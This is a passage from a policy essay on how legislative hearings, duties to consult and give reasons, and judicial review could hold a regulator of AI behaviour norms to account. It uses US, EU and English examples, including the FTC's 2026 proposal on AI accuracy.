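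Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints, is poorly suited to AI behaviour norms because most users never notice that a norm has changed their answers. Misleading complaints are also easy to produce. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question fifty times in slightly different words and send the worst answer to a legislator. That answer may be genuine but provide almost no evidence of what most users see.

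Routine "police patrol" oversight would make hearings less dependent on transcripts that members choose themselves. A committee could ask an independent regulator to put the same few hundred questions to the major models every year and publish all the answers before a scheduled hearing. Members could still bring their own transcripts, but they could also see how typical these were. This approach costs more, and some years the hearing would be dull, which is why McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid it.

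### Which regulators Congress calls

An AI norms body would probably have leaders with fixed terms and required expertise, and US agencies of this kind seem to face fewer hearings. Feinstein's *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* (2017) counted the hearings that congressional committees held between 1991 and 2006 on each of about 11,000 reported problems across 271 agencies. Committees paid less attention to agencies whose leaders served fixed terms or had to meet conditions such as relevant experience or party balance. Of the 271 agencies, 37 had leaders with fixed terms and 42 had conditions on who could lead them.

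The finding bears on an old dispute about whether independent agencies are independent of everyone or only of the president. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held the view that they are independent only of the president, and said they had exchanged presidential control for greater subservience to Congress. Feinstein concludes that the features protecting agencies from presidents also protect them from Congress. He suggests that legislators gain less from questioning leaders whom politicians cannot easily replace.

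The evidence is weaker for the Senate, where the link with fixed terms disappeared after controlling for the agencies' other features. Congress also chooses which agencies to protect, so their subject matter may explain some of the difference. A low number of hearings could mean that an agency is free of pressure, that nobody is watching, or that its leaders already do what the committee wants, which the EU's Court of Justice called "prior compliance".

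Politics also affects which problems get a hearing. Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when the full chamber was politically close to the committee and far from the agency. A committee that disagrees with its chamber about abortion might therefore avoid a hearing on a norm for how chatbots discuss it, even if the committee dislikes the norm, because the hearing could prompt a law it dislikes more. A legislature that wants regular scrutiny of an AI norms body should put a hearing date in the statute and not rely on committees to volunteer.

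### Whether hearings change what agencies do

Feinstein's 2018 study is the broadest test of whether hearings work. He collected 14,431 problems reported at federal agencies between 1991 and 2012, most from inspectors general and the rest from a congressional audit office's annual lists and critical editorials in two newspapers. For each problem, he checked whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether the same kind of problem recurred at the same agency the following year.

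Committees may pick problems that are unusually easy or hard to fix, so comparing all problems that had hearings with all those that did not would be misleading. The study therefore paired each of the 5,202 agency problems that had a hearing with a similar one that did not. The problems in each pair came from the same two-year Congress and the same subject category, out of 42, and were matched as closely as possible on press attention, the agency's function and the politics of the agency and committee. Problems came back 33.3% of the time after a hearing and 40.9% of the time without one, a relative reduction of 18.5%. The estimates were similar whether or not one party controlled both the presidency and the House.

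The matching makes this much better evidence than a list of successful hearings, but it cannot account for factors such as how much a problem mattered to party donors. The measure of recurrence is also rough, because it counts a new problem in the same category as a repeat and a problem that inspectors and editors stopped mentioning as solved. The study would also miss any cases where an agency fixed a problem to avoid a hearing.

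The results are least certain for the problems that most resemble disputes over AI behaviour norms. Feinstein separately tested the most politically charged problems, including disputed rules and complaints that an agency was too harsh or too lenient. The estimated reduction was 14.6%, but it was not statistically significant. Among seven broad groups of problems, the evidence of any effect was weakest for civil rights and liberties.

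Ban and Hill studied whether hearings reduce improper payments, a problem on which hearings should have the best chance of working. Both parties want fewer of these payments, and the error rate is a percentage that researchers can compare between agencies. Using data from 2000 to 2021, they tracked how each agency's rate changed after its officials testified about the problem, allowing for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

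In each year after a hearing, an agency's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average. The average rate in 2021 was 5.9%, higher than in 2005, despite dozens of hearings and several laws. The estimated drop depends on the statistical method. One alternative model suggested an average drop of 1.5 points in the years after a hearing, while another, designed to avoid a known bias in the main approach, showed no substantial effect. Rates appeared to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials looked harder for errors, though this estimate is very uncertain.

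The two studies are compatible, since a hearing might often get an agency to fix a specific failure but do little about a chronic one. They suggest that a committee could get a regulator to publish overdue guidance or repair a faulty test. They give much less reason to expect hearings to improve how models handle contested questions, where legislators disagree about the goal and there is no agreed error rate.

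### The FTC and children's advertising

Congress's treatment of the FTC between 1978 and 1980 is the standard warning about political pressure on a regulator. The agency had proposed banning television adverts aimed at children too young to understand what an advert is for. It also proposed banning adverts for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth from programmes for somewhat older children, and making sellers of other sugary foods pay for health messages.

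The proposal relied on the FTC's power to stop "unfair" practices, a word that Congress had left largely undefined. In *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (2015), Kovacic, a former FTC chair, and Winerman, a longtime FTC lawyer, explain the risk of such a mandate when discussing the agency's competition powers. A broad power encourages legislators to demand that the agency go after whatever annoys them. When it does something new, other legislators, and sometimes the same ones, attack it for overreaching.

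Advertisers, broadcasters and food companies lobbied against the FTC's proposed rule on children's advertising. Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly closed the agency in the spring of 1980. The FTC Improvements Act, passed that May, barred the agency from basing the rule on unfairness and suspended its power to make unfairness rules for advertising generally. The act also let Congress veto any future FTC rule by a vote of both houses. The FTC abandoned the proposal in 1981. The next year Congress used its new veto against a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects, but the courts struck down the veto.

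Techdirt's column on the FTC's AI proposal treats the episode as a lesson in regulatory hubris, and that reading has some merit. The agency's own staff concluded in 1981 that advertising to very young children was a legitimate worry but that a ban would be impractical. Congress was also entitled to take back a power it had granted, and it did so by a public vote.

Congress decided the question while the FTC was still considering the evidence. To stop one proposal, legislators also put the agency's other work at risk, including its fraud cases. Afterwards, its commissioners had good reason to consider what Congress would tolerate before what the evidence supported. Kovacic and Winerman observe that Congress has tended to answer complaints about the FTC with exemptions for particular industries and temporary limits on spending, while leaving its broad mandate alone. They think this suits legislators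 because it lets them intervene again.

An independent regulator that could prohibit "unfair" or "misleading" AI answers would be exposed in the same way, since a legislator could call almost any answer on a political subject unfair or misleading. A narrower mandate, such as ensuring that models disclose when they are giving an opinion, would give legislators less to dispute at each hearing.

### The European Parliament and the AI Office

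The European Parliament has questioned an AI regulator more regularly than most legislatures have, though its powers are limited. Its internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint working group to follow how the Commission carries out the AI Act. The group first met in October 2024, and its co-chairs report to the committees.

According to the European Parliament, experts drafting a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content described their progress at the meeting of 4 February 2026 and discussed it with members. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, then presented the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, and discussed it with members. Because the labelling code was unfinished, members had more of a chance to influence it than to judge it. Members can also comment afterwards, as the group's co-chairs did in July 2025 on the code for general-purpose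 models.

Some of the most useful information came from outside the working group, when Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked the Commission in writing how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. The figure does not show how many of them work on manipulation or other aspects of what models say, but members can use it to start asking about staffing and money.

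The EU treaties require the Commission to reply to Parliament's questions, but AI companies have no such duty. In spring 2026 MEPs wanted to ask Anthropic about Mythos, a model the company had held back because it might exploit software flaws. The internal market committee invited Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, along with Virkkunen, Sioli and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. Anthropic declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

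The committee debated the subject on 6 May without Anthropic present. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that one member asked the Commission how it could reduce the risk of people using such models "for political ends". Anthropic appeared on 14 July, but sent a member of its technical staff instead of Heck, whom the committee had requested. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak as concluding that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

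The European Parliament can withdraw a company's lobbying passes, as it did with Amazon in 2024 after the company turned down invitations, but this is a mild penalty for a company that does not want to attend. A committee of the US Congress could have issued a subpoena. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models, so members of Parliament depend on the Commission to obtain the facts and report them.

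The European Parliament's sanctions against the European Commission are poorly suited to overseeing AI behaviour norms. Parliament can block some of the follow-up legislation that the Commission adopts under the AI Act, but not guidelines. Although it can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, it cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office. Irish law partly addresses this problem by requiring the chief executive of Ireland's AI office to appear before parliamentary committees.

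### A hearing on the competing-views rule

The committee reviewing the rule on competing views might obtain the regulator's guidance, letters to developers and test results. Some members will want to know whether the rule works, others will want the models to treat their own side better, and many will want both.

| Subject | Question that asks for an explanation | Question that presses for an answer |
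|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | How did you decide which views count as "main"? | When will you add the view of this religious group? |
| Climate change | What evidence led you to treat the cause as settled? | Why have you not told developers to give sceptics equal space? |
| Test results | How often did your graders disagree about whether an answer was balanced? | Will you make this model stop praising the other party's policy? |

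The committee could limit its questions to the regulator's methods and results. Kovacic and Winerman draw a similar line for competition agencies. They think legislators may say at a hearing that merger policy is too strict or too lenient, but should not be able to stop the agency from blocking a particular merger. This distinction is harder to maintain for AI behaviour norms. A general remark about merger policy doesn't decide the next case, but even a general remark about how models should discuss abortion comes close to dictating the answer.

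Legislators can signal what they want even through proper questions about method, by asking only about abortion at every hearing. Strictly limiting them to such questions would also have a drawback, since they should be free to say that the rule itself is a mistake. If they want different content, they can propose an amendment and vote on it in public. The limit would still help a fair-minded chair, but the majority party usually chooses the chair and can change the committee's rules.

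Courts can enforce a ban on legislators' questions about pending cases. In the 1950s senators pressed the FTC's chairman about a merger case against Pillsbury, a flour company, before the agency had decided it. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against Pillsbury because the questioning had denied the company a fair hearing. An AI norms body should have the same protection when it is deciding whether to fine a developer.

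Norms are more difficult, because the regulator may always be revising one, and a ban on questions about norms under revision would leave the committee with nothing to ask about. The committee could question the regulator about a draft during public consultation, when everyone else can comment too, and then stop until the regulator publishes its decision.

Neither safeguard covers contact outside the hearing room. Ban and Hill use records of 34,419 contacts between members of Congress and 11 federal agencies between 2005 and 2014. Most contacts concern ordinary constituency business, but a private letter about a chatbot's answers could influence a regulator more than an hour of public questions. A regulator should therefore publish its correspondence with legislators about AI behaviour norms, with constituents' names removed, and keep a public log of calls and meetings. Some people would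 still evade these rules, but a commissioner who received an improper request could log it without accusing anyone.

A committee with equal numbers from government and opposition parties would make it harder for one side to demand its preferred answers. The committee should also let the minority call some witnesses, as the US House of Representatives does, and convene some hearings, a right that neither chamber of Congress guarantees. Feinstein instead recommends stopping legislators from choosing their own committees, so that each committee looks more like the full chamber. Either reform would help with questions that divide the parties, such as assisted dying.

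Legislative hearings would do little to hold a regulator to account where the parties agree. Legislators from every large party have an interest in how chatbots describe sitting politicians, their voting records and their scandals, and small parties and independent candidates may have no seat on the committee. Hearings on this subject need witnesses from outside the legislature, and the regulator should publish its test results before members can comment.

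## Duties to consult and give reasons

Legislators hold hearings only when they want to, but a duty to give reasons applies to every rule a regulator makes, including rules that no politician has noticed. In its fullest form, the duty requires the regulator to publish a draft, invite objections and then explain its decision in writing. The written explanation gives a court or committee something to judge, and without it, consultation would not make the regulator accountable.

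### From proposal to final reasons

The best-known consultation procedure is "notice and comment", which the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for most binding federal agency rules. The agency first publishes its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily official journal, and names the law that gives it the power to act.

The agency also opens a public file, called a docket, for the studies and data behind the proposal, so that outsiders can check them for mistakes. The act does not mention this step. Judges added it, notably in a 1973 case about pollution from cement plants. In that case, a federal appeals court objected that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on emissions tests without telling the industry in time how it had carried them out.

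Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider every comment but has to answer only the significant ones, roughly those that, if correct, would give it a reason to change the rule. A single letter pointing out an arithmetical error is significant, but ten thousand identical emails opposing the rule may not be. If the final rule differs so much from the draft that nobody could have anticipated it, the agency has to consult again.

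Finally, the agency publishes the rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments. The act requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but agencies that expect a lawsuit often write hundreds of pages. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

Agencies do not always follow these steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal, often by claiming an exception for urgent matters.

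### The duty in EU and English law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every EU legal act to state the reasons for it. This duty binds even the EU's legislators, whereas the US Congress can pass a law without explaining it. But for a general rule, the EU's Court of Justice accepts an account of only the overall situation and the rule's aims. The reasons usually appear in numbered paragraphs, called recitals, at the start of the text. The AI Act has 180 of them. Another treaty article requires the Commission to consult widely, but commenters can rarely do anything if the Commission ignores their points.

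English law has no general duty to consult or to give reasons. The country's highest court said so in 1993, although in the same case it required the home secretary to explain how he set minimum terms for prisoners serving life sentences. Parliament has imposed such duties in some cases. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, must publish draft rules with an estimate of their costs and benefits, and later publish its response to comments.

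A public body in England that consults must do so fairly, even if no statute requires it to consult. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the London borough of Haringey, which had asked residents about a cut to council tax support without mentioning other ways to absorb the loss of government funding. Residents could not comment usefully on the choice because they had seen only one option.

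| | Must the regulator consult? | Must it publish reasons? | Must it answer comments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, binding rules | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, the significant ones |
| European Union, legal acts | The Commission must consult widely | Yes | No general duty |
| England | Only if a statute, a promise, past practice or fairness requires it | Only if a statute or fairness requires it | It must consider them, but need reply only if a statute says so |

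### Soft law as a way round the procedure

Duties to consult and give reasons are weaker for soft law. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts "general statements of policy" and rules that merely interpret existing law from its notice-and-comment requirements. The EU treaty requires legal acts to state reasons, and its list of legal acts includes regulations, decisions and even recommendations, but not guidelines or codes of practice. In England, the statutes that require consultation mostly do so for binding rules.

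There is a good argument for the exemption. Firms want to know how a regulator reads the law, and officials who had to go through a year of procedure before answering might stop answering, or answer only the firms that phoned them. But firms tend to follow the guidance. For a 2019 study of federal guidance, Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 officials, industry lawyers and campaigners, and found that companies often felt strong pressure to comply even when officials did not intend to bind them. Some needed the agency's approval for a product, some dealt with it every week and wanted to stay on good terms, and some had compliance staff whose job was to avoid trouble.

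Most chatbots need no government approval before release, so their developers are under less pressure to follow non-binding guidance than companies whose products do need approval. But a large developer may deal with the same regulator over privacy, advertising and mergers, and may also be hoping for federal contracts. It can also comply easily, by adding a sentence to a system prompt. A norm in a guidance note could therefore change millions of answers as fast as a binding rule.

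A company that challenges soft law in court can show how little legal force it has. In 2005 the US Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on open internet access and said it was not adopting rules. Three years later it tried to enforce the statement's principles against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with customers' file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, cite the case as a precedent for the FTC's AI proposal. The case shows that a court will not treat a policy statement as law, but a large company needed about two years of litigation to establish this.

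Regulators can consult on soft law voluntarily. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which went through three published drafts before the final version in July 2025. The AI Office did not have to explain to participants why their suggestions were not adopted.

### Whose comments change rules

A right to comment is of little use if agencies ignore the comments or listen only to some commenters. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether this happens, using about 30 rules from four US agencies that dealt with workplaces, railways and highways, and nearly 1,700 comments on those rules. For each comment, they recorded whether the writer wanted more or less regulation, then checked which way the final rule had moved from the draft.

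Businesses and their associations sent 57% of the comments, and public interest groups sent only 6%. The agencies tended to move in the direction that business commenters wanted, more so when businesses made up a larger share of commenters. Other commenters had no comparable influence.

The study does not prove that the agencies favoured industry, because industry's comments may have been better. A railway, for example, has technical knowledge about brakes that an agency needs. The study also covers fairly obscure rules, and it starts from the published draft, so it misses any influence lobbyists had before then.

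Campaign groups often try to make up for weak influence by asking many supporters to send the same letter. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Steven Balla and colleagues examined more than 1,000 such campaigns in 22 EPA rule-makings and found that the agency was less likely to change a rule in response to a mass campaign than in response to other comments. This is roughly what the law requires, since the number of people who sign a letter does not make its argument stronger.

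The number of people who hold a view seems more relevant to AI behaviour norms than to other rules. If a regulator has to decide which views on assisted dying count as "main", it has to consider how many people hold each one. Public comments are a bad way to count them, because people who feel strongly are more likely to write in. The regulator would do better to commission a survey and use the comments to find arguments it had missed. It should also expect most of the detailed comments to come from AI developers, and could pay disability groups, religious bodies and others to prepare comments of similar quality.

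### Fake and machine-written comments

The number of comments for or against a proposal is a poor measure of public opinion because people submit fake ones. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal US net neutrality rules were fake. The rules stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of the fake comments, most of them in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million under invented names in support of the rules.

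Language models remove the most obvious sign of fake comments, which is repetition. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model that was primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal agency received, and people he asked to tell them apart from human ones did no better than chance. He then withdrew his comments.

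An agency that weighs arguments is better protected against floods of machine-written comments than one that counts them. It should consider a good point even if a machine wrote it. But a sender who wants to waste the agency's time can now produce thousands of different comments that each make a plausible technical claim, some of them citing invented studies. Officials can use AI to sort the comments and check references, but they still have to decide which claims deserve an answer. An AI norms body could ask commenters to disclose who paid for a comment and to attach any evidence they cite.

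### Whether the duty slows regulators down

Lawyers have complained since at least the early 1990s that procedure and the fear of lawsuits have "ossified" American rule-making. A 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave this some support. The 16 rules it examined took about four years on average, and the slowest took almost 14. In 2012, GAO found that workplace safety standards issued over three decades had taken more than seven years on average.

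Since 1975 the FTC has had to use a special procedure, which can include public hearings with cross-examination, for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Jeffrey Lubbers, an administrative law scholar, calculated in 2015 that rules under this procedure had taken 5.57 years on average, against 2.94 years for FTC rules under ordinary notice and comment. The subject matter may explain some of the gap, since the special procedure covered some of the agency's most disputed proposals.

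Yackee and Yackee's 2010 study of US federal rules from 1983 to 2006 found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from issuing many rules, or from doing so fairly quickly. US agencies still publish roughly 3,000 final rules a year. Most are routine and get through easily, while contested rules get stuck, which is probably why other studies disagree. Neither kind of study counts the rules that agencies never attempted because they expected trouble.

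A norm on a contested subject, such as how chatbots discuss abortion, could take four years to issue, and by then the models it was drafted for might no longer be in use. The comment period accounts for only a month or two of the delay. Most of the time goes on research, internal review and preparing for court. A regulator that needs to act quickly could issue a temporary norm with brief reasons, collect comments while it is in force, and give full reasons if it wants to make the norm permanent.

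### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC's AI proposal went through a comment period without the duties that normally follow one. Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) traces the proposal to a defeat in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump instead issued Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

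The order's main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The FTC missed its March deadline, and in May Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. On 1 July 2026 the FTC released the proposal anyway, by a 2–0 vote, and gave the public until 31 July to comment. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency said in a footnote that the narrower law "poses many of the same concerns".

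#### The deception theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the agency applies this test to AI. Companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give accurate answers, and users reasonably believe them. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue an ideological aim therefore deceives its users, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

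A company does not break the law when its model invents a fact because of technical limits, but it might if it understates how often this happens. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks do not concern the FTC either. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

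Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, points out that the theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company could openly sell a left-wing chatbot, but the FTC reads a promise of neutrality into the sale of any AI system, so a company that says nothing about ideology can still break the law. He thinks this clashes with the FTC's decision in a 1980s case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. The FTC refused to treat the manufacturer's silence as deception because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

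#### The evidence

The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own advertising, which, according to PPC Land, described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency also cited Anthropic's research on people who ask Claude for personal guidance, and a Forbes column's figure, attributed to Anthropic, that over 90% of users do not check AI answers further.

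The FTC cited evidence that people trust chatbots, but no evidence that any company has secretly steered one. It offered a hypothetical instead, in which a developer "could be tempted" to correct what it sees as historical injustices, although real cases were available. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The groups say the FTC has taken no action against xAI, and see this as a sign that it will enforce the policy selectively.

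Critics also object that the FTC cited no survey, no study of consumer understanding and no complaints, although it expects companies to support their own claims with evidence. The companies' advertising may even count against the FTC's theory, since "safe, accurate, and secure" and "truth-seeking" are different promises and customers can choose between them. The FTC could reply that a policy statement only announces how it reads the law, and that it would prove its facts in each case. But its theory depends on a general claim about what users expect of AI systems, which it could have tested with a survey before publishing the statement.

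#### The objections

Groups that seldom agree opposed the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw it, as did the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which said that following a political agenda damages the FTC's credibility as an independent agency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a developer that follows a state's anti-discrimination rules misleads nobody. It cited a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted companies that use AI for decisions on jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems do not discriminate. The poll measured what people want, which is not quite the same as what they expect from a chatbot.

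Free-market groups liked the FTC's criticism of state laws but not its solution. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and agrees that a patchwork of rules would burden developers, but it opposes federal "algorithmic speech policing". The Cato Institute observed that the FTC's precedents involved promises anyone could check, such as a firm advertising no hidden fees and then charging them, whereas no one can check "truth-seeking" in that way. Cato also worried that a developer that sent risky questions to a weaker model for safety reasons might look deceptive, though the FTC's exception for preventing cyberattacks partly addresses this concern.

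Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Few critics dispute this point.

If the proposal had been a binding rule, the FTC would have had to answer the significant objections, and answering them well would have required work that it had not published.

| Objection | What a good answer would need |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows what users expect (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF) | A survey of users, with the questions and results |
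| "Accuracy", "objectivity" and "best output" have no definitions (Arnold & Porter) | Worked examples of lawful and unlawful training |
| Obeying a state law deceives nobody (EPIC) | A provision of a state law that forces a company to mislead |
| Officials cannot tell steering from error (Cato Institute) | A test that separates the two, tried on real models |

The agency nearly conceded the point about definitions, acknowledging in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

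#### Why the comment period counted for less

The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a notice and shows 40 comments by 20 July, though most of the organisations that commented did so in the last two days of the comment period. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the agency would mostly ignore the comments, but said they would "still matter for the record". By the end of August 2026 the FTC had apparently neither adopted the statement nor replied to the comments.

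A court can strike down a binding rule because the agency failed to answer a significant comment. The FTC did not have to invite comments on its policy statement, and it does not have to answer them. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) called the invitation a "curious step" because it was not required. A court probably could not review the statement until the FTC uses it against a company. A binding rule on deception would have required the FTC to show that the practice was widespread and to offer a public hearing.

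The FTC's proposal can affect developers before it is final. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a vague standard makes developers cautious, so the agency gets compliance it would otherwise have to obtain "by rule, with a record, subject to challenge". A developer may have rewritten part of its specification in July 2026 as a precaution. No one outside the company would know, and a later withdrawal of the proposal would not necessarily reverse the change.

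The FTC had no dissent to answer either, because it no longer has members from the other party. Moriarty points out that support from such members might also have made the proposal more credible.

Voluntary consultation is still better than none. The GSA, for example, softened its contract clause after public comments. A legal duty to consult is meant for agencies that would not do so voluntarily.

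### Reasons for the competing-views rule

An AI norms body that wanted to make the rule on competing views could do much better than the FTC. The outline below uses invented facts and figures.

| Part | What the regulator would publish |
|---|---|
| Facts | It put 300 contested questions to six widely used models, 20 times each. Two models argued for one side in more than half of their answers on assisted dying. All prompts and answers are in the public file. |
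| Value judgement | Adults should see the main opposing arguments before an AI system offers a conclusion, even if answers become longer. The regulator cites the section of its statute that supports this aim and admits that no test can prove it right. |
| Rejected alternatives | No rule; a label on answers that take a side; publication of system prompts; a duty to decline contested questions. Each has an estimate of its costs and the reason for rejecting it. |
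| Trial of the draft | Three developers put the draft rule into the system prompts of test versions. Answers on assisted dying covered more views. On climate change, one model began giving unfounded doubts equal space, so the regulator excluded questions of settled fact. |
| Answers to comments | A disability group complained that graders had treated its argument as a religious one. The regulator changed the grading instructions. |
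| Dissent | One of the five members would have required only a label, because she thinks longer answers will put people off reading any of the arguments. |

When a regulator separates the facts from the value judgement, critics can see what kind of objection to make. A developer that doubts the figures for assisted dying can rerun the prompts. Someone who thinks chatbots should simply give their best answer is disputing the value judgement, and should tell the regulator so or ask the legislature to change the statute.

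The statement includes the rejected alternatives for the same reason that Haringey's residents needed to hear about the options their council had rejected. One alternative is to require developers to publish system prompts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggested that the law might do this, and cited a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some openness of this kind. Publishing an existing prompt would not force anyone to take a position on assisted dying. But it would reveal little about leanings that a model acquired in training, and the regulator could give that as its reason for going further.

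The trial is the most expensive part and probably the most useful. Changing a system prompt only roughly approximates retraining a model, so the regulator should repeat the tests once developers have retrained their models to follow the rule. Even a rough trial might reveal false balance on climate change before millions of users saw it.

A dissent costs almost nothing, so the statute should require the regulator to publish dissents and should protect the members who write them.

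These duties would achieve little if the regulator settled the hard questions in guidance and private letters. They should therefore cover any document the regulator expects developers to follow, whatever it is called. For a minor clarification, a page of reasons and two weeks for comments would be enough. If a developer asks privately whether abortion counts as a contested question, the regulator should publish the answer, after removing any trade secrets.

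### Whether anyone can give reasons for a value choice

Some people will object that no experiment can show that a chatbot ought to present several views on assisted dying, so a statement of reasons for such a rule might only disguise the regulator's preferences. There is some precedent for this worry. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that US agencies routinely presented policy choices about chemicals as scientific findings, partly because courts were less likely to challenge science. A strict duty to produce evidence can make this worse by teaching officials that "we think this is fairer" is not an acceptable reason.

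Evidence cannot settle a value choice, but the choice usually depends on some facts. If a regulator favours a rule because it helps people understand a debate, and tests show that users understand the debate less well afterwards, that reason no longer supports the rule. The regulator must also be consistent. If it calls assisted dying contested because a quarter of the public opposes it, but refuses to call another moral question contested when opinion divides in the same way, it owes the losing side an explanation. If it cannot find one, the most likely cause is that its members favour one side.

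Scholars call this kind of scrutiny "process accountability", in which the forum judges how the regulator reached its decision rather than the decision itself. Committee members who disagree about assisted dying can still agree that the regulator ignored a good comment or hid an unfavourable test, but such findings do not establish whether the rule is good.

A regulator's reasons may also show that it should not be making the choice. If its statute offers no guidance and its only argument is that its members prefer one approach, the legislature should decide. Regulators have a motive to misstate their reasons, because an honest statement would make this easier to see.

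Some people will still disagree with a rule however well the regulator explains its reasons. A religious believer may object that presenting her faith's teaching as one view among several already treats it as less than the truth. The regulator cannot refute this, and more testing would not help. It can acknowledge that the rule is not neutral towards her belief, explain why it still prefers the rule to the alternatives, and cite the section of the statute in which elected legislators gave it the power to choose.

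## Judicial review

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body's decision was lawful, reasoned and fairly made. A believer who finds the regulator's reasons unconvincing can write to a legislator, who may ignore her, or try to sue. Unlike a committee, a court has to decide every claim that meets its conditions. But the conditions are strict, and a challenge to an AI behaviour norm may fail them even when the norm has changed millions of answers.

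### The stages of a challenge

Judges first ask whether the claimant has standing, the right to bring the case. In US federal courts, the claimant must show a concrete injury that the regulator caused and that a ruling could put right. English courts ask for a "sufficient interest" and have let campaign groups such as Greenpeace sue. Bringing a case in the EU's own courts is harder. Since *Plaumann* (1963), someone challenging a general measure has usually had to show that it singles them out, although a 2009 treaty change relaxed this for some measures. Everyone else has to sue in a national court, which can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

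Deadlines also prevent some people from bringing a claim. A claimant has about two months to file in the EU's courts and at most three in England, compared with six years for most US rules. A European user who discovers after a year that a norm has changed a chatbot's answers is therefore too late to challenge the norm directly.

The court then asks whether it can review the measure yet, or at all. American judges generally review only "final" agency action, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. The EU's courts can annul only acts that are meant to have legal effects on others.

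If the case proceeds to review, the judges examine the decision itself, and how closely they look depends on the standard of review. If they find a serious mistake, they may annul the measure, or send it back to the regulator for better reasons and leave it in force in the meantime. Sometimes they grant no remedy. English judges, for example, must normally refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake.

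Annulment is a weaker remedy for AI behaviour norms than for most rules. A judge can annul a norm in a day, but models already trained to follow it will keep doing so until someone retrains them.

### Whether the reasons fit the evidence

The leading American case on the reasons regulators must give for their decisions concerns car safety. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In 1981, under a new president, the road safety regulator NHTSA cancelled the requirement. It had expected airbags in most cars, but manufacturers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly of a kind that drivers could detach and leave off. NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives. State Farm, an insurer, sued.

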